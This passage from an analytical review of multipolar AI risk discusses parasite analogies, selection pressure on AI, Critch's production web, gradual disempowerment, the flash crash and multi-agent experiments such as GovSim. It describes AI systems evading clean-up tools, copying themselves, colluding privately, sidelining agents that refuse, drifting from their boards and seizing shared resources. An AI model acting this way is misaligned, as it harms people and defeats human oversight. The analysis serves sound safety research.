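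Another, less comforting difference is that Frank's model predicts restraint only because there are many hosts. A strain that harms its host less can do better than a greedy strain in another host, and over many generations it becomes common. Humanity is, for this purpose, a single host. If greedy AI systems ruined it, there would be no second humanity with gentler systems to outgrow the first, so this kind of selection could not favour restraint. AI systems would need some other reason to be careful, such as foresight, regard for people or fear of being shut down.

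### Whether parasites exterminate their hosts

Boudry considers it likely that some AI systems will one day reproduce without human supervision, and that people would find these very hard to eliminate. He doesn't expect the end of the world, partly because of how parasites behave. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that parasites "almost never kill off their host populations", that viruses often become less lethal over time, and that evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory. He regards computer viruses as the closest thing to wild AI. Some of them alter their own code to escape detection, but in decades of competition between attackers and defenders they have caused no real catastrophe.

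The standard example of a virus growing milder is the myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control a plague of rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within several years milder strains had replaced it, because a rabbit that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The most common of these strains still killed between 70% and 95% of rabbits without resistance. Much of the later fall in deaths came from rabbits evolving resistance. *Next Step in the Ongoing Arms Race between Myxoma Virus and Wild Rabbits in Australia Is a Novel Disease Phenotype* (Kerr, Cattadori et al., 2017) found that the virus had since become more dangerous again in response.

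Australia still has plenty of rabbits, so the case supports Boudry on extinction. But it is not a reassuring model for people, because a host population can survive an arms race in large numbers even if most of the individuals alive at the start have died.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is the main counterexample to his claim about extinction. It infects the skin that frogs and other amphibians use to regulate salts and water, and it can stop their hearts. *Amphibian Fungal Panzootic Causes Catastrophic and Ongoing Loss of Biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) linked the fungus to the decline of at least 501 species over half a century, 90 of which are presumed extinct. Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) objected in a published comment that the evidence for many of those species was weak and that they could not reproduce the analysis. The exact total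 is uncertain, but few biologists doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species.

It can do so because it doesn't depend on any one host species. The fungus infects hundreds of species, and some, such as the American bullfrog, usually carry it without falling ill. Its spores can also swim and survive for a time in water. When it kills the last frog of a vulnerable species in a mountain stream, it survives in other species.

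It is still fair to say that parasites "rarely" exterminate their hosts, since most amphibian species are still alive. The record is somewhat biased, because a parasite that lived on only one species and wiped it out would have died out too, usually before any biologist could describe it. But it is more useful to ask which parasites are the exceptions. The chytrid fungus suggests that a host is in most danger from a parasite that can survive without it.

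Today's AI systems depend on people to run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken parts, so a system that killed those people would soon stop working. If robots took over those jobs, people would be in the position of the vulnerable frogs, and the usual reason for a parasite's restraint would no longer apply.

Boudry's argument is also only about extinction. In the Americas the host populations survived, as he would have predicted, after losing perhaps nine people in every ten. He adds that humans did exterminate many large animals during the last ice age, but he thinks uncontrolled AI systems would be worse placed, since they would face well-behaved AI systems working for people. ("Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people" examines that defence.)

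### Natural selection and AI

Harmful pathogens such as smallpox evolved without anyone designing them, because strains varied, passed on their traits and left unequal numbers of descendants. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the same conditions, since developers produce many variants, base new systems on old ones and keep the versions that do best. Because companies and armies compete, he expects the most successful systems to be those that take over people's jobs, deceive others and gain power. A company that refused to use such a system would fall behind competitors that used it.

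This bears on the first premise of the argument that AI systems wouldn't need to form a bloc to harm people, which is that many systems would give people no weight. If Hendrycks is right, this could happen without developers all making the same training mistake, because competition would favour indifferent systems wherever indifference gave them an advantage. The rivalry that was supposed to protect people would then be producing the danger.

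Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to him in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems undergo selection, but argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Wolves became dogs because people chose which animals would breed. They say AI systems are likewise *domesticated*, since companies, customers and regulators decide which ones to copy and mostly want helpful, obedient systems. Selfish traits would be likely to evolve only in *feral* systems, which reproduce without humans choosing among them.

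Müller and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but disagree with Boudry about how close the second one is. Their clearest existing example is Tierra, a program from the early 1990s in which pieces of computer code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody designed the parasites that evolved inside this sealed simulation, or the programs that later evolved to exploit them.

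They think current research is moving towards such conditions, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own programming agents and tests each new version. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people wrote the programming tests that determine which versions have offspring. He seems right, because an agent that fails the tests has no other way to reproduce.

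Müller and colleagues also question the analogy with farm animals. Breeders selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades without finding them any harder to control. That is weak evidence, since a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a modern AI agent may be able to write software and use other computers.

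They next object that control over AI is not centralised. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some people will select for addictiveness or skill at attack. Boudry grants this, but points out that dogs never had a central breeding programme either. Thousands of owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, not one dominant kind. He would still call a system bred for cyberattacks domesticated, because its harmfulness serves a human purpose. The distinction is sound, but it may matter little to the victims of those attacks.

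Müller and colleagues are most persuasive on what happens after control fails. They argue that unless an attempt to suppress an evolving population is completely effective, it favours the members best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million self-copying programs are loose on the internet, and 100 of them can evade a certain clean-up tool. Each use of the tool destroys 99% of the others, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The first clean-up would look like a great success, but about 1% of the programs could now evade the tool. After the second, half could, and after the third, 99%.

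Boudry accepts the antibiotic comparison but expects defenders to adapt as well. He also thinks blind selection would need thousands of generations, or perhaps millions, to produce a drive for dominance. But the HUN-REN summary notes that AI systems could pass on what they had learned, which animals can't do genetically, and could improve their offspring by design rather than through random mutation. Generations could also be short for a program that copies itself in minutes.

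In the summer of 2026, PNAS, which had published *Evolvable AI*, printed a short version of Boudry's criticism and a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour tend to miss rare disasters. For instance, if a system fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, a million tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

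Boudry answers the point about behaviour by saying that dog breeders managed well enough without knowing any genetics. That is true, but breeders did not face the risk that one dog in ten million would do irreparable damage. His deeper objection is that a language model has no stake in its own survival. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in a real sense, because moths with better false eyes leave more offspring. Nothing comparable depends on whether a chatbot's lie succeeds, so he thinks the chatbot only appears to deceive.

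Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think regulators would first need a way to measure when a system had become capable of evolving. They propose adding such an assessment to existing risk management.

The argument that no bloc is needed could hold even if Boudry is right that AI systems will stay domesticated. Domestication would make them unlikely to evolve a will to dominate people, but they could cause harm through shared resources without such a will, just as tame cattle can strip a common pasture.

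## Harm from competition itself

AI systems that do roughly what their owners ask can still collectively do serious damage. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs charge more because demand seems to have risen. Although every system has done its job, hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

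Harm from competition differs from the harm that many misaligned systems would each do independently. A factory AI that dumps waste in a river would dump it with or without rivals, and ten of them would do about ten times the damage. A reservation system with no competitors, however, would have little reason to book tables that nobody wants. Many cases mix the two. At the village aquifer, each system would have pumped water anyway, but competing led them to pump more than they would have as a bloc.

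The systems don't form a bloc in either case. The factory AIs ignore each other. The reservation systems respond to each other, but each would much prefer the others to stop, like depositors in a bank run.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and how people want them to behave. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two rescue drones search the same valley and leave the next one unsearched. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as happened with the restaurants. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people need them to compete, as the pricing programs did. Only collusion requires coordination, so guarding only against AI conspiracies would leave society open to miscoordination and conflict.

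Hammond and colleagues point out that making every AI loyal to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because owners have conflicting interests. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) gives the example of medical aid after an earthquake. One agent acts for a charity that wants to help whoever needs it most. Two others act for governments that each want their own citizens treated first, and a fourth acts for a transport company that wants to keep costs down. Each agent could serve its owner faithfully, and the medicine could still go to the wrong people.

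### Critch's production web

A misdirected delivery is a long way from a catastrophe. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tries to show how competition could get there. In his main story, humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause:

1. Technology firms sell AI tools that manage a company's staff and money better than its managers do. Companies that don't use the tools fall behind.
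2. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and eventually they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the *production web*.
3. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with generous payoffs.
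4. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow the money. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily prove in court that the companies are doing harm.
5. People come to realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
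6. The companies no longer have to please people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then varies the story to see what difference it makes, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, the tools replace engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, which pushes stricter countries to relax theirs. A much faster version begins with trading programs that deal in a new digital currency and reaches factories that build other factories early in its second year.

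Critch calls something like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments as tkgilbert, describes it in terms of roles. The structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators, may explain the outcome better than any particular firm's choices.

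If Critch is right, shutting down one dangerous company would achieve little, because its customers would go to another. Making one AI system safer might also achieve little if the changes slowed it down. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

The companies in these stories do coordinate to some extent. They trade, and in the fastest version three of them agree to divide the Earth. But they make these agreements to get supplies and avoid a war, not to get rid of people. A company that expected its competitors to spare the farmland would have at least as much reason to build on it. The farmland disappears because many buyers each want some of it, without the companies forming a bloc against humanity.

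The story assumes that companies always make the most efficient choice. One reader of the post objected that large companies can survive inefficiency for years, and that customers may turn against a company they dislike. Both would slow the process and might give governments time to act.

### Losing control without a fight

Christiano describes another slow loss of control in Part I of *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works best when results are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and count which ones work, but there is no comparable way to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her. He argues that AI will make people much better at getting what they can measure, which may not be what they want. Police forces could reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors could grow richer on paper while losing any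 real control over their money.

For a while, people notice these problems and correct them with better measures and new laws. But the economy increasingly consists of systems that are extremely good at satisfying the existing measures, and these systems obstruct attempts to change the measures. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors try to do something useful with their profits, and their advisers persuade them that they have succeeded. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts that there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

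Most of these systems do what someone told them to do, but not what that person meant. Their misalignment is fairly mild, and none is dangerous on its own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people to function. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a business needs workers. A government that mistreats its people may face strikes, desertion or falling revenue. AI could remove this influence by doing the work these people do.

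A general strike would be disastrous for a state that got 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If automated companies paid that 80% instead, the government could outlast the strike. Some oil-rich states are already in a similar position, because their revenue comes from oil and they have less need of their citizens' consent.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would make the others worse. Automated companies would have more money to influence laws, the new laws would allow more automation, and AI-written news and entertainment would make all this seem normal. None of it requires an AI system that seeks power. Each decision to replace a person could make sense to whoever made it, because the machine was cheaper or better.

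Retired people do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful voters in many democracies, which suggests that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. They are an imperfect guide to how humans would fare in an automated economy, though, because the workers who support them have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and AI workers would have neither reason to support humans.

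### Why the AIs wouldn't warn their owners

In the discussion under the post, Christiano said he found Critch's story hard to believe. He saw no reason why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen, if they were running out, as it did to build factories. It could explain to its board where the competition was heading, then approach the AIs running other companies, which would have the same reason to want a deal. An AI that knowingly let its shareholders suffocate would be badly misaligned, so on his view the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

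Another participant made the same argument about governments. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion of the roughly $130 trillion world economy, and China for more than $14 trillion. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. The governments would be few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it. They have already avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

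Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition would reduce it. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but none can arrange it, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

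He added that an almost perfectly aligned AI will still go wrong if it makes enough decisions, just as a tiny chance of a catastrophic act adds up across a thousand independent systems. This is a serious worry if a single mistake can't be undone or if mistakes build on each other, but much less so if someone notices and corrects most of them.

Christiano was not persuaded. He answered that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

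They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of what they earn, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that by the time the whole economy had grown 10,000-fold, that company's share of it would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is closer to a third. Even with half its original share, the company would be 5,000 times richer than at the start, so a small fraction of its wealth could support a great many people.

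Critch accepted this for the long run but, like Carlsmith with his locusts, worried about the period when rivals are still competing for position. He imagined a faction that cares only about growth making its country more productive, which leads a rival country to encourage a similar faction to keep up. Christiano objected, as in his strategy-stealing argument, that people who care about human welfare could invest just as carefully. Critch answered that growth is a simple aim, so factions in different countries could cooperate on it more easily than their governments could on complicated human values. Christiano saw no reason to expect this, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose business, whatever the two had in common.

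Christiano's argument about well-aligned systems is stronger than Critch's. Critch's argument requires AI systems that are good enough to stay in use but not good enough to prevent their owners' deaths, and he doesn't show that such systems would be common. In 2021, Critch personally estimated the chance of human extinction this century from such a race between cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

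But Christiano's objection applies only to systems that care about their owners. It also requires those systems to coordinate to rescue people from a disaster they could cause without any agreement. Misaligned systems might still negotiate a limit if the competition threatened something they needed, but they would have no reason to do so to preserve the farmland or oxygen that people need.

An AI chief executive that faithfully serves its company's owners does not necessarily serve everyone. People who own no shares have no such AI to negotiate for them. Another participant pointed out that even shareholders may do badly, because a company can raise its share price by poisoning the river they drink from.

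### The flash crash

Fast automated systems have already produced a small disaster that none of their owners intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators published a joint report on the crash that September.

Traders were already nervous that day. At 2:32 pm, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This reselling increased the trading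 volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

At 2:45, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices there soon began to recover, but the disruption had already spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, including some at a cent and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

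The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The fund's program also did as instructed. However, the interaction between the programs doesn't fully explain the crash. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders he never meant to carry out, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

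The crash shows that automated systems can do harm together before any person understands what is happening. It is much weaker evidence about whether that harm could be permanent. The exchange could stop trading, and the trades could be cancelled because they were only entries in a record, but the destruction of farmland can't be undone that way. The production web would also unfold over years, so the speed that made the crash hard to stop would not be the main difficulty.

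### AI agents that share a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents running on the same language model manage a shared resource. In one scenario, they share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses.

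The agents can catch ten tons each per month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double back to 100. If each tries to catch just 11 tons a month, they leave 45 tons in the first month, 35 in the second and 15 in the third, and empty the lake in the fourth.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery, a shared pasture and a pollution problem. Most models usually exhausted the resource within the simulation's 12 months, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

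Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Later work gives some reason to doubt that more capable reasoning solves the problem by itself. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game in which players can contribute to a common fund or benefit from others' contributions without making their own. Some ordinary models cooperated well. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little.

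More communication doesn't always help either. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents shared a goal. When some of them were able to talk privately, they could end up pursuing their own goals at the group's expense, though they didn't always carry out what they had plotted. Großmann also cites a proposal by Truong and colleagues to test whether monitoring and penalties would stop AI agents from overusing shared computing power or memory, which would be closer to real conditions than experiments with an imaginary lake.

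The fishery results support the claim that agents can ruin a resource without wanting to. They also count against the idea that copies of one model will automatically cooperate, since all five fishers were copies. But as with the village aquifer, nobody except the fishers can act. In reality, people could close the fishery without the fishers' agreement.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

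A company may use a team of AI agents with different jobs. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team behaves as well as a single agent built on the same model. Their main experiments used models that Anthropic had trained to follow Claude's constitution, a written set of principles.

The researchers devised 12 tasks in which doing well for the business conflicted with behaving well. In ten of them, an imaginary consultancy had to write a business plan. Each of these tasks was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, for example over discriminatory lending. The consultancy's agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed each other. In the other two tasks, a team of coding agents built software. One program recommended news articles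 from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Other language models graded the business plans. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, for example by counting the sepsis cases the program missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals on average than single agents but scored lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7.

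Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For a plan to expand a social media company, single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41. For a plan to sell more painkillers, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42. In a sample of 74 plans, human graders who didn't know which plans came from teams also found a gap.

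Shen and colleagues give two main reasons. First, an agent that works on a small part of a problem tends to lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole problem. Second, when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the plan without it. Having agents review the work did not close the gap.

What happened to the agents that refused is a small example of Critch's robust process. The group wrote the plan regardless of which agents objected, much as the friends reached their restaurant. If a developer trained one agent in ten to be exceptionally principled, the other nine might stop writing to it.

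The study doesn't show that competition does harm, however, because the agents were all on the same team. They coordinated on a business plan, not against people. The study also doesn't fit neatly into Hammond and colleagues' classification, since the agents cooperated well on their assigned goal but failed to respect limits that their training was supposed to have taught them. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to create a conflict between profit and ethics, and they don't claim that every model would show the same gap. Großmann, who cites the study as evidence that "alignment does not compose", points out that none of the experiments he discusses shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

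A bad business plan also does no harm by itself. For a catastrophe to happen, many companies would have to carry out such plans in areas where the damage was permanent, and regulators would have to miss it. The scenarios all come from cases that a regulator caught.

### People as bystanders in a war

War is the clearest case of harm from rivalry. In a story that Critch calls "Flash War", two countries that both want to prevent a war use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack, so the result is the same.

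This risk grows with the number of participants, as it does for any catastrophe that a single failure can cause. In a hypothetical example, if each country's system independently had a 0.1% chance per year of raising a false alarm that started a war, the chance of war within 50 years would be about 10% with two countries and 39% with ten.

The Cold War provides some evidence that people in the chain of command can help. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and he reported it as a false alarm. A government that feared losing those minutes might give the decision to a machine.

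In the discussion under Critch's post, one participant doubted that leaders would completely and permanently hand over such a decision to a system that was bad at it. The participant argued that an AI capable of running a war should also be able to predict that its own strategy might kill everyone, and would say so. The reply was that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other things, and might be afraid to take back control once the fighting had started. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, although recommending an action is very different from launching missiles.

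In Critch's story, the AI systems fight on behalf of countries, so people are among the parties. People could also be bystanders in a war between misaligned systems fighting for themselves. Hammond and colleagues would call such a war "conflict", but the term describes only what goes wrong between the agents and leaves out the people who live where the fighting takes place.

The Thirty Years' War, which devastated much of central Europe between 1618 and 1648, shows how badly bystanders can fare. Armies on opposing sides took food from the same villages and brought disease with them, so the villagers gained nothing from the armies being enemies. Historians' estimates of the Holy Roman Empire's population loss range from about 15% to more than a third, mostly from hunger and disease rather than battle.

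Those armies needed the villages to keep going, since they planned to return for food. AI systems that could maintain their own machines would not need people in that way, but they would probably share a power grid with them. The quickest way for one system to disable a rival's data centre might be to cut off electricity to the whole city, including its hospitals and water pumps.

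## Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect people

The argument that AI systems could harm humanity without forming a bloc includes the premises that rivalry among them doesn't prevent the harm and that people can't enforce limits on them. Those who reject these premises have different hopes about what would protect people. Strong AIs might fight each other and leave the weak alone, or they might need laws among themselves that would also cover people. They might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. AIs that are friendly to people, or that merely fear other AIs, might stop the dangerous ones. Each possibility has to be assessed separately, because something that prevents a war may not prevent a water shortage.

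### A duel that favours the worst shot

*Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999) poses a problem in which Smith, Brown and Jones fight a duel with pistols. Smith never misses, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing a single shot at whichever opponent they choose until only one man is alive. Jones, the worst shot, has the best chance of surviving.

Mathematicians call a three-way duel a *truel*. Ferguson explains in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* that the worst shot, Jones, should fire into the ground until one of his two opponents, Smith and Brown, is dead. If Jones hit Smith, Brown would fire next with only Jones to aim at, and Jones would survive only one time in nine. If he hit Brown, Smith would kill him at once. But while Jones wastes his shots, Smith and Brown aim at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. Jones then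 gets the first shot at the survivor.

When Smith fires before Brown, he kills Brown, and Jones has an even chance of hitting Smith. When Brown fires before Smith, he kills Smith 80% of the time. Jones then wins the remaining duel with probability f = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/5)f, since he either hits at once or must survive Brown's reply and try again. That gives f = 5/9. If Brown misses, Smith kills him and Jones again has an even chance. So when Brown fires first, Jones's chance of winning is 0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 49/90. Smith and Brown are equally likely to fire first, so Jones's overall chance is the average of 1/2 and 49/90, which is 47/90.

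Other rules can also favour weak players, as the title of Amengual and Toral's 2006 review, *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, suggests. People might not share this advantage if they were the weakest party in a world of powerful AIs. Jones does well partly because he has nothing that Smith or Brown wants, and partly because shooting him would use up a turn.

Suppose Jones is guarding a loaded pistol, and anyone who shoots him can pick it up and fire again immediately. Smith can now kill Jones and then Brown in a single turn. Brown also does better by shooting at Jones first, since he hits both men 64% of the time, whereas shooting at Smith first gave him only a 36% chance of winning. Jones's best plan is now to shoot at Smith whenever he gets a turn, but he usually dies before this can help him.

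Or suppose that Smith and Brown can each get rid of Jones without using a shot, perhaps by opening a trapdoor under him. Each would do so to avoid facing him later.

| Rules | Smith survives | Brown survives | Jones survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original duel | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| New draw before every shot | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Jones guards a loaded pistol | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| The others can remove Jones without using a shot | 60% | 40% | 0% |

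Rivalry among AI systems would give an AI a reason to take the power stations, chip factories and data centres that people own, because it would need them to defeat its rivals. If people posed no threat, it could take them without much risk to itself.

In a variant of the model, each duellist wants only to survive and doesn't care who else does, so all three can fire into the ground forever. AI systems might behave this way if their goals didn't conflict, but then there would be no rivalry to protect people. Ferguson's analysis also excludes alliances, and Jones would do much worse if Smith and Brown agreed to target him first.

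### The colonial powers

For four centuries, the European powers fought each other in almost every generation while conquering much of the rest of the world. They sometimes agreed on how to divide it. Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic in 1494 to separate their claims. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of 14 governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African ruler took part. European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914.

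These agreements reduced the risk of war between the colonisers, but conquest didn't depend on them. Rivalry could be a reason to conquer. In 1885 Britain declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland, now Botswana. Britain had little use for most of the land and mainly wanted to keep Germany, which had just claimed the coast to the west, from linking up with the Boer republic to the east.

Some peoples did benefit from the quarrels. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, bargained with both Britain and France for decades, but their position weakened after Britain drove France out of Canada. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 with the help of rifles from Italy's rivals. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because each empire preferred a neutral neighbour to a border with the other. It still had to give up large territories to both.

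Misaligned AIs might likewise want people as a buffer against a rival. But Ethiopia and Siam also had governments and armies that could exploit quarrels between the colonisers, who were human beings and wanted labour, taxes and customers. People might have much less to offer AIs.

### Whether the law would cover people

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about the rules that AIs would live under. According to Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), Hanson expects developers to design AIs for roles that people have now, so the AIs will think and act roughly as people do. He expects legal and social incentives to then restrain them, as they restrain people.

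Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, holds a similar view. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he points out that clever people don't ally against everyone else, even though they might win if they did, and he doesn't expect AIs to do so either. He thinks AIs would compromise, trade and settle disputes under laws descended from ours. People could then keep their legal rights, and perhaps considerable wealth from their investments, even after AIs had become far more powerful.

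Barnett's main reason is that an AI that tried to seize everyone's property would in effect be starting a war, which would waste resources and which it might lose. People's weakness would make them easier to defeat, but he argues that it would also make them less worth defeating, because they would be no threat. This argument addresses fear as a motive for attacking people, but not the case of the loaded pistol, which Jones's opponents want so they can use it against each other.

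The case for relying on law to protect people is stronger if robbing people would also alarm other AIs. Suppose a hundred AIs hold property under the same laws as people. If the fifty strongest seized people's land, the other fifty might reasonably wonder whether they were next, which would give them a reason to defend the law. But they could stop worrying if everyone expected the strongest AIs to take property only from people.

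American law drew such a line in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). The US Supreme Court weighed two claims to the same land, one based on a purchase directly from Native Americans and the other on a federal grant. Chief Justice John Marshall explained that European nations had agreed to respect each other's claims to land they discovered, to avoid fighting over it. Native Americans could go on living there, but they could not give a private buyer good title. The rule kept order among the colonisers while taking rights away from the people who already lived on the land.

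Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from training AIs for the human economy to expecting them to have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws against killing or overpowering people would still bind AIs once they had most of the "hard power", meaning the ability to use force. Human history gives some reason to doubt that they would, since the Roman general Sulla and Napoleon both used troops under their command to overthrow governments they had served.

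Even AI systems that obeyed every law could harm people. An AI could legally buy water rights that a town's residents couldn't afford to keep, and a legal system designed around the needs of machines might not treat waste heat as damage. The law would protect people from shortages only if it contained the right limits.

### Who could enforce limits

Governments can enforce limits on AI systems today because people own the machines and run the courts, police and power stations. They can revoke an AI company's licence or cut off a data centre's electricity. Premise 5, that people can't enforce limits, is therefore mainly a claim about a future in which these measures no longer work.

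Rivalry could help people keep control of AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein repeats Schelling's observation that a mob of twenty could easily overpower one man with six bullets, but if its members can't coordinate, none may want to be among the first six. Goldstein suggests that a wide range of AI designs, which think in very different ways, would make it harder for AIs to coordinate, which is the effect described in the balance-of-power objection. A government that could shut down only a few systems at a time might then be able to control many more.

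Suppose instead that each of the twenty wants to steal a different object in the room, not overpower the man, and they all reach at the same moment. Six bullets can stop at most six of them, even if the twenty hate each other. AIs that each slightly exceeded a limit on water or electricity would be more like these thieves than like the mob, and an inspector who could examine only six of them a month would fall behind.

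Rivals can also inform on each other. Competition authorities in many countries waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which makes cartels harder to keep secret. An AI that wanted more electricity might similarly report a competitor for taking too much. This would help people even if the informer didn't care about them, but someone would still have to act on the report. In Critch's production web scenario, countries with stricter rules lose business to countries with looser ones, so each government has a reason not to act.

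### Bargaining instead of fighting

Goldstein asks whether AIs and people would go to war if their goals conflicted. He starts from a standard political science theory that treats war as a costly lottery. Two sides are dividing some resources. If they fight, a share d of the resources is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. If one side's chance of winning is p, war is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other.

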